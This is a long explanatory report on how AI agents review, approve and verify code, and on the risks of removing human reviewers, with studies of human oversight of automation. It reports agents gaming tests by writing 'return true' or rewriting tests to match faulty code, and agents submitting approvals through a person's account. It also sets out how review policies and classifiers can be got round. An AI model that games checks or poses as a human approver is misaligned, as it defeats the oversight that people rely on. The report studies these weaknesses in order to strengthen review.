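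Suppose the same engineer then asks an agent to change the layout of invoices, which this company counts as ordinary code. Code Review finds no problems, so the requirement drops from two people to one, and the engineer already counts as that person. If GitHub's branch protection requires one approval, Claude's approval satisfies it. The change can merge without a colleague having looked at it. The engineer may not have looked at it either, because the rule counts whoever opened the pull request, and "/ship" opens it in the engineer's name.

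Changes to test files need no human approval. If a bot updates the simulated payment processor that the tests use, and Code Review passes, the update can merge without anyone reading it. Customers never run test code, but a bad update to it can hide errors in the code they do run. For example, if the update makes the simulated processor accept any key, a later billing change that creates a new key for each attempt will pass its tests. Two people still have to approve that billing change, but they will see that its checks passed.

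A team can also lose its human checkpoint through the way it configures the policy. The policy blocks nothing until an administrator makes the Claude Approvals check required on GitHub. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the rule also requires a passing review. The policy can't use the results of automated tests, so those need their own required check.

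Mawer mainly objects to the first starter policy in Anthropic's setup guide, which treats nearly all code the way this example treats ordinary code. Claude Approvals always requires human review of changes to the policy file and a few others, but not of changes to CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which contain instructions for coding agents, or to the folder that defines a project's automated checks. Under the starter policy, an author could therefore change the instructions for every agent on the project without a colleague reading the change.

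The documentation that Mawer quotes also warns that text written by a pull request's author can influence a classifier and so reduce the number of reviewers the change needs. Mawer concludes that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but never remove them, because wrongly sending a change to the security team wastes only a little of the team's time, while wrongly classifying a change as routine removes the person who might have noticed the error. Under this rule, a team could still waive review based on plain facts, such as which files changed, but it would save much less reviewer time because a file's location is a crude guide to risk. The Claude Code team uses a classifier both to add and to remove reviewers.

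### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author, and without an increase in reverts or incidents. To measure progress, it tracks the number of human approvals and comments on each pull request and how long the pull request waits for a person.

Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and the build and shows the results. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context, without the first agent's conversation or its reasons for thinking the work is finished. By the time a person sees a typical change, Claude has reviewed and corrected it at least once.

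Opening the pull request starts three more checks. Automated tests run on several operating systems, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, then other agents vote on each reported bug. The author sees only the bugs confirmed by the vote. A separate security review looks for weaknesses an attacker could use. The change can't be merged while a finding from either review remains open.

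A classifier then labels the change as needing approval from no person, one or two. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, gives documentation as an example of a change that needs nobody. Some files always need a person's approval, whatever the label. These include billing, the program that updates Claude Code on customers' machines, and the definitions of the automated checks, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The billing fix would therefore reach a human reviewer on this team too.

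Approved changes enter a merge queue, which applies each one to the latest version of the main code and runs the checks again. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. After the merge, the team relies on staged release and quick reversal to limit the harm from any faults that were missed.

The team had to limit its reviewing agents as well. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the pull request's author to rethink the approach. The team also turns past incidents into test cases, and changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if doing so improves its score on those cases.

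Other companies sort changes by risk in different ways. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a system that predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. A low-ranking change written by a bot can merge automatically if it also passes fixed rules, a model's review and a final round of checks, while riskier changes go to people. Raising the cutoff from the 25th percentile to the 50th makes half of changes eligible on this score instead of a quarter, so this adjustment alone can remove human review from a large amount of code. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, also considers the author's record. Most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review, but an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review can't skip review again until their record improves.

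### What the results show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is evidence that review did not become much worse, because much worse review should have raised the reverted share.

These figures are weaker evidence about the total number of faults. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in September than in June. The figures also come from a company that sells the tools, and they have no comparison group. Anthropic released stronger models during the same period, which could have reduced faults under any review process. claudenews suggests that the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for its agents.

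Counting reverts misses some kinds of harm. If an engineer repairs a faulty change with another change, or turns off the feature it belongs to, nothing is reverted. Security holes that nobody has found don't lead to reverts, and neither does code that works but will be hard to modify next year. The count also doesn't measure how much harm a reverted change did. In the billing example, the company might revert the fix within an hour and count one revert, even though several thousand customers were charged twice.

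The evidence for removing people from particular files has a similar weakness. If Code Review caught all 30 known issues in a group of files, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because a reviewer with that rate would catch all 30 about one time in 20. The known issues also exclude any that both Claude and the human reviewers missed. Once people stop reading those files, the team can no longer compare Claude's findings with theirs, so it learns about a miss only when something goes wrong. Adding incidents to the test cases helps with later faults of the same kind.

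### Does anyone need to understand the whole codebase?

Code review also helps people understand the codebase, and that job is left undone when machines do the reading. The Claude Code team says nobody has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and it is quoted in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) as saying "we don't think anyone needs to". A person who needs to know how some part works can ask Claude. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* reports that engineers used to find the person who wrote the code and now ask Claude first.

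The reply has some force, because hardly anyone understood the whole of a large program before coding agents either. But on most teams, each part had a writer and a reviewer who understood it, and together they could usually explain an outage. If an agent writes a change and the classifier doesn't require a reviewer, there may be nobody who understands it. The team limits this risk by keeping code owners for the critical parts, and its engineers sometimes prepare written explanations of complicated changes for colleagues.

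Claude's explanations also have to be right. claudenews objects that Claude both writes the code and explains it, and that the team has not made clear how it would notice a mistake that Claude states confidently. An engineer who knows the billing service may notice that an explanation of its retries is wrong, but one who has only asked Claude about it has nothing to compare the answer with. They can still test the explanation by running the code, which is slower but doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

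### How accurate AI reviewers are

Most published figures on AI reviewers come from the companies that sell these tools. Anthropic reported in March that 54% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced Code Review. Reviews found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

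That last figure sets only a lower limit on false positives, because an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it. None of these numbers gives the false-negative rate. Measuring that requires another way to identify the missed faults, such as planting them or waiting to see which changes fail. The two error rates also trade off. Osmani notes that Claude's review command has effort levels, and that the lowest reports only the most certain findings while higher ones add less certain findings. A team that chooses a reviewer that makes fewer comments will probably miss more faults.

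A model may also overlook faults in code it wrote. In Claude Ship, Claude can write the change, review it, fix the findings and approve the result. The Claude Code team also uses only Claude reviewers, according to paddo. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of serious faults. If their misses were independent, all five would miss a given fault only about 0.2% of the time, but if they all miss the same faults, the group still misses 30%. Voting can't fix this, because the agents vote only on bugs that one of them has already reported.

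The developer who writes as paddo has published one of the few relevant measurements. After Claude reviewed a change, paddo had a second model, such as Codex, Grok or Gemini, review it too. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, 51 of these second reviews could be matched to an earlier Claude review of the same change. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real after checking, and in 29 it found a serious one. One such bug made the code count a refund twice after the payment service Stripe timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

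These numbers are rough. Twelve of the 29 reviews with serious bugs came from a single large pull request. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. There is also no comparison with a second Claude review, which might have found some of the same bugs simply because it was another attempt. Because Claude decided which findings were valid, it may have rejected correct findings about the kinds of bugs it tends to miss.

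A test by paddo comes closer to showing that models repeat their mistakes. When several models attempted the same real programming tasks, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol ignored the same instruction in all four of its runs, each at a different effort level. The test covered only a handful of tasks and measured how well models write code, not how well they review it. Still, if a model makes the same error on every attempt, it's reasonable to expect that it will sometimes miss that error when reviewing. Adding a second model from another company is an easy precaution, provided something filters out its false alarms.

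### What companies do in practice

Most companies have not gone as far as Anthropic. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reported the results in November. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. Many companies evidently do both, with an agent reading first and a person afterwards.

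Human review is often shallow. Most respondents (58%) said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (68%) also said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, a decision that risk classifiers are meant to make. Only 22% of organizations track the defects that reach production, so few could tell whether their reviews work.

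CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and would benefit if companies concluded that human review can't keep up. That interest might explain why the survey included a question about the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, which 45% said was review capacity. It would not explain why so many respondents admitted to approving code they only partly understood. The answers are respondents' impressions of their own organizations, and 52 of the 377 didn't finish the survey.

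An approval recorded as a human's may not come from a human. *Who Approved This?* (Bashi, 2026) examined 12 weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Bashi is technical lead. Branch protection there required approval from an account other than that of the change's author. All 263 merges into the main code from 3 October, excluding automated dependency updates, met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's GitHub account, and GitHub recorded it as the lead's.

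The company had set its agents up to work this way. An agent reviewed a colleague's pull request, confirmed that the checks had passed and submitted the approval. Bashi made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, and nobody recorded which. The study covers a single small company and was done by the person whose account was involved, so the 27% doesn't show how common the practice is. But any team that lets agents use its members' accounts can end up with the same gap in its records.

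The two other engineers at Bashi AI said in the study that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the changed lines. For the billing fix, a reviewer could do this by asking how the payment processor treats a repeated key. An approval record can't show whether anyone asked, but it can show whether a person or a machine approved the change. Claude Approvals does this by posting its approvals under a separate bot account. Bashi also recommends recording who made the decision separately from which account submitted it.

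## Shipping software whose code no person reads

Bashi AI's rules still required human approval, although an agent sometimes gave the approval instead. A few teams have deliberately dropped that requirement. The best-known is a three-person group at StrongDM, a company whose software controls access to other companies' systems. The group's two rules, published in February 2026, are that people must not write code and must not review it. This is level 5, the dark factory, on Shapiro's scale.

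### StrongDM's software factory

A software factory is a group of coding agents that take tasks from a queue, write the code, test it and move it toward release. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM's factory began. Justin McCarthy, then the company's chief technology officer, founded the team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. They soon found that agents would cheat on narrow tests by writing "return true", which reports success without doing any work. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

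The team addressed this with scenarios, which describe everything a user does to reach some goal and are often stored outside the codebase. For the billing fix, a scenario might be that a payment stalls, the service tries again, and the customer's statement shows one charge. A model judges the outcome. The team then estimates what share of runs across all scenarios would probably satisfy the user, and calls this share "satisfaction".

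StrongDM's product connects to services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack. Thousands of test runs an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits, and provoking some failures there would be dangerous. The team therefore built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Simon Willison, who visited in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that agents wrote the imitations from each service's public documentation. Taylor wanted each one to work with the popular client libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service.

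According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter, and agents do the rest, so no person reviews the code. The engineers also spent heavily on models. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security holes, so the account shows that three people could build a complicated product this way, but not how reliable or secure it was.

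Later events don't settle that either. On 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy published the rules, the identity-security company Delinea announced that it had agreed to buy StrongDM (Delinea, 2026). It completed the purchase on 5 March. McCarthy now runs a new company, Diffusion, which builds software factories for high-stakes uses. *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September Delinea began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine its own code for storing and managing privileged credentials. StrongDM also published a specification for the factory's coding agent, without code, and lists versions that outside programmers have built from it.

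### Other teams that stopped reading

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex wrote every line of code, including the tests and release tools. In five months, a team that began with three engineers merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and produced about a million lines of code. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes the rule more strictly, as no human review at all.

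The team blocks few merges because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This policy is reasonable for a product with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, but less so for a billing service, where correcting an error also means issuing refunds and apologies.

Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the code, including poor ones, so OpenAI's engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules. Background agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the code will stay coherent over several years.

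Dex Horthy, co-founder of the toolmaker HumanLayer, had a worse experience running a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) reports that it ended in a failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. Tests can keep passing while the code becomes harder to change, so a team may not notice the problem until it needs a person who understands the system and no longer has one.

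Osmani concludes that an agent's code can go unread if the task has a quick, inexpensive check that the agent can't easily fake, such as a nightly job that fixes a single kind of style violation. Osmani would keep people reading changes to logins, billing and public interfaces, and StrongDM's product falls squarely into the logins group. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Vercel, a web-hosting company, instead sorts individual runs, labeling each one "success", "flawed", "blocked" or "manual" and shipping only the successes. The "manual" label marks work the software factory isn't yet allowed to finish alone.

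### What replaces reading

A team that doesn't read its code has to find faults by watching what the software does, in behavioral tests before the merge and in a staged release after it. Once a person or monitoring program detects a fault, the team can revert the change or use a feature flag to turn off that part of the running program.

The table applies these safeguards to four faults that an agent might introduce into the billing service.

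| Fault | Tests of behavior | Release to 1% of customers | Switch or revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices won't open | Catch it if any test opens an invoice | Errors rise within minutes | Fixes the problem |
| Each retry gets a new key | Miss it if the simulated processor accepts any key | A few double charges, easy to overlook | Stops further double charges, but refunds remain |
| A customer can open other customers' invoices | Miss it unless a test tries to | No visible sign, because ordinary use still works | Closes the hole once somebody finds it, but can't recall copied data |
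| The service saves the wrong tax on each charge | Miss it unless a test checks the saved figure | No sign until somebody checks the accounts | Restores the code, but the saved figures stay wrong |

Staged release works best for catching frequent faults. Suppose the software charges a customer twice whenever the payment processor is slow, which happens on one charge in 1,000. If the first stage covers 1,000 charges, the team should expect one double charge, but there is a 37% chance that none occurs. By 10,000 charges, the fault is much more likely to have appeared, but about ten customers will have paid twice.

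Security holes are harder to detect by monitoring released software for errors, because they produce none until an attacker uses them, and perhaps not even then. Releasing to one percent of customers first only limits how many people are exposed during the first few days. Teams can search for holes directly, with security scans or with agents that attack the software, but a clean result doesn't prove that the software has none.

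Corrupted data is the opposite problem, since a team may detect it easily but be unable to undo it. Reverting the tax change leaves thousands of wrong figures in the database. Restoring last week's backup would fix those but also erase a week of genuine payments. Somebody has to work out which records are wrong and what they should have been, which is harder if nobody knows what the faulty code did.

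Switches and reverts can also fail. If the billing service retries charges in two places and the agent put only one behind the switch, turning the switch off leaves the other running. A team can catch this by testing the switch in a sandbox before release. Reverts get harder as the team merges more changes. At OpenAI's rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, a team of seven merges more than 120 changes in a working week, and some of them may depend on the one being reverted.

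### When agents write both the code and the tests

Willison asks how anyone can prove that software works if coding agents write both the program and its tests, and calls this perhaps the most consequential question in software development right now. Much of the value of ordinary testing comes from a second person's different assumptions. An agent that misunderstands a request may build the same mistake into both the code and the test. Osmani describes an agent asked to add GitHub as a login option. The page has room for only three options, so the agent removes one that customers use, and the tests still pass.

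Hidden scenarios solve part of this. Willison compares them to an outside testing team, because the coding agent can't tailor its work to checks it hasn't seen. They would be less effective if the agent kept receiving reports of its failures until every scenario passed, since each failure reveals something about the scenario.

Scenarios also can't catch a mistake that the code and the test environment share. Suppose the real payment processor deletes a key after a day, a detail that is easy to miss in its documentation. One agent builds an imitation that keeps keys forever, and another writes a billing service that retries failed charges two days later. Every scenario passes, but real customers pay twice. Taylor's use of existing client libraries is a sensible defense, because people outside the project wrote them. But a library can format requests correctly regardless of how long the processor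 keeps a key, so it might not reveal this mistake.

The satisfaction score is also a weak measure of security because it doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. A score of 99% might mean that one run in 100 ended with a clumsy message, or that one in 100 let a stranger into a database. An average suits a feature that people use many times, but it is a poor way to judge access controls, where a single failure can expose the data they protect.

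Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the same worry about shared blind spots and another about responsibility. If an access system fails because of an error in code that no person wrote or read, the failure is hard to trace to anyone's decision. A customer who asks how the vendor built the product can get a truthful answer but be unable to judge it, because no industry standard defines an adequate satisfaction score. The essay also warns that engineers who stop reading code will lose the skill they need when something breaks.

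The critique overstates the absence of people. In its account, no human wrote the test that validated the code, but engineers curated the scenarios. A company can name someone to answer for a product who hasn't read its code, as companies already do for software they buy. Who is liable for a defect is a separate legal question. The point about lost skill is harder to answer, and Horthy's four months are at least one case that supports it.

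### Proof in place of reading

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases it runs, a formal proof covers every case within a precise statement, such as "for any input, this program never reads memory outside its own data". A person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The checker is not a language model, so it doesn't share the agent's blind spots.

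Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models unusually well because the proof checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model then tries again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

Formal verification used to take too much work to be practical for nearly all software. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

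The method in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random data to a library to try to crash it. Many open-source projects already have one. The method compiles the library and harness into one program so that an invalid memory access causes a crash. Software then generates the statement to prove, which is roughly that the program finishes without crashing on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's checker verifies it.

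If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the patched version. An agent could cheat by patching a program until it did too little to crash, much as StrongDM's agents wrote "return true". The system therefore penalizes patches and logs every one for audit. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

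Nobody has to read the 600,000 lines, but the guarantee still depends on the checker, an accurate model of the processor and operating system, and the statement being proved. The proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. Leip has since announced a proof covering the complete behavior of an x86 program running on Linux (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

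### Choosing what to prove

A person still has to judge whether the statement being proved is the right one. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover a second read, which any customer's program could make.

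Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legitimate sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every well-behaved program that uses it. Their agents built such harnesses for 29 libraries, and the researchers checked the harnesses by hand. Proofs about these harnesses are harder, and the researchers have released them as open challenges.

Having a model write the statement too would bring back the problem of agents that write their own tests. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which an agent produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The software accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another case, a model formalizing the false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies the first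 equation, so the formal version was provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that specializes in formal verification, but anyone can check that example.

For the billing service, an agent could prove that every charge carries a key, but that is also true of the faulty version, which creates a new key for each attempt. A better statement to prove is that all attempts to charge a customer for the same month carry the same key. Even this doesn't guarantee that nobody pays twice, because the processor might delete the key after a day. Someone who knows payments has to notice the assumption that the processor keeps the key long enough, and decide whether it holds.

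*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, and the researchers didn't have to inspect it. But they set out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their prompts to the agents came to about three times as much text as the paper.

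## How reliably people catch a machine's errors

The person who approves the billing fix protects customers only if they notice that the key changes on every attempt. Branch protection can block the change until that person approves it, but it can't ensure that they see the fault. Psychologists studied this problem in industrial plants and cockpits long before anyone reviewed an agent's code.

### Bainbridge's argument

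*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers plants where a computer runs the process. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the computer and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't replace this. They take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and by then they are out of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire that skill.

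Watching a machine is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then expects the operator to check those decisions. Practice can't solve this problem, because the operator can't retrace the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". Operators seldom have to step in on the most reliable systems, so those systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

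Code review avoids some of these difficulties because the reviewer can take time over a pull request, reread it, or run the code. But the argument about skill applies directly to engineers who no longer write code, and reviewing dozens of mostly sound changes a day is much like monitoring a display that rarely shows a problem.

### Experiments on automation

Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people watch a machine that is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. An engineer who reviews one agent's work while directing three others has such competing tasks.

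A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
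|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped when it worked but hurt when it failed. The scores measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not the size of the effect. Of the two harms, the loss of awareness has weaker support, since four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

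The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the score for routine performance was +0.68 and the score after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and other researchers doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces.

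A coding agent is well past that line, because it chooses the fix and carries it out. But the experiments measured how people did when they had to resume a task by hand, which is more like Horthy's team debugging a program nobody had read than a reviewer looking for a fault in a finished change.

### Finding faults in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer's problem more directly by having 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automated checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

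Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In one task, the code had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed it 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest defect, so the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

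Nearly all participants did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have exposed the fault. Some reran an example, for instance, or asked the agent to check its own work. The table shows how many tasks reached each stage. Participants did three tasks in each round and saw the results of the first round before starting the second.

| Stage reached in tasks with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
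|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk tied to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

The clearest gain was in recognizing and fixing defects. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the feedback probably helped too, and reviewers at work seldom get any. Most organizations in LeadDev's survey didn't track the defects that reached production.

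Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates the benefit of looking longer.

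A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive, though it is consistent with research on complacency.

These tasks were small and low-stakes. An engineer who knows payments might do much better on the billing fix, but would also have to review a larger change in a larger program.

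Telling people to be careful often doesn't work. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 76 developers used a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure algorithm, and kept relying on it despite warnings. In another experiment, 47 developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. A third, with 58 developers, found only marginal differences, so the effect on security varies with the task.

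Labeling code as machine-written makes reviewers look at it longer, but it is unclear whether this helps them catch errors. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labeled as a model's work. Reviewers looked at the labeled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements did not show that they read them more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

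A model's review may not help with serious faults either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. At companies where an agent reviews code before a person does, the agent's comments can draw the person's attention to small problems.

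### What happens outside the laboratory

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects went down, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

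Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and updates to the agents during the study may have improved their code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality. Without one, their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

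A study of one company gives some reason to doubt that lenient review was letting more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labeled change than after merging another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The evidence is weak because the study couldn't link bug fixes to the changes that caused the bugs.

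*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed about 116 developers, and about 99% said they had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Those who read more carefully reported such bugs less often, but they were also more experienced, which may be part of the reason.

### Whether agents weaken the skills that review needs

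Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a small web game. One was an agent that edited their code. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

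All the students then had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better because they started with better code. Once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, they did worse than the others. Students who pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

Developers who use AI may lose skill as well as fail to understand a particular program. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Developers who handed all the coding to the AI did worst. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that junior engineers may lack the skills to validate AI-written code if AI has stunted their development.

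The harm may depend on how people use the tools. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. The results fit the view that skill suffers when AI replaces practice but can grow when AI supplements it. Yao inferred who was using AI from signs such as fewer failed attempts, and so may have misclassified some people.

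There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when an agent does the work, but much less evidence that experienced engineers lose the ability to review. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents found no fewer defects than people who seldom did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists reviewers' fatigue and skill development among the subjects that still need controlled studies. Bainbridge's remedy would be for engineers to regularly write some code by hand, but none of these studies tested whether that preserves the ability to review.

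### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI

An approval on GitHub doesn't show whether the reviewer used any skill. Adam Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, audited all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of the 263 merges that met the second-person rule, 71 did so only because an agent had approved them through Manji's account.

GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when. Manji also had transcripts of the agents' sessions, which show the commands each agent issued. After the team began working under the rule in late September, agents submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to colleagues' pull requests. In most cases, the agent ran a script that approved the change if its automated checks had passed.

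Neither source shows who decided, because an agent issued the same command and left the same entry on GitHub whether it was passing on Manji's decision or deciding alone. Nobody can now tell how many of the 71 approvals a person decided on. In 57 of them, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it, so the record may show two people when two agents did most of the work.

An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges but may not have read all the code. One of the two engineers said that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, then the engineer checked their findings and decided. An engineer working this way may miss whatever the agents missed. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so couldn't confirm how they decided on those approvals. The audit also found that some changes bypassed the rule, mostly while the company was still introducing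 it.

### What a real check requires

A person at a checkpoint needs enough time, the right information, relevant skill and the authority to refuse. The company also needs a record of who decided, or it can't tell whether the other conditions held.

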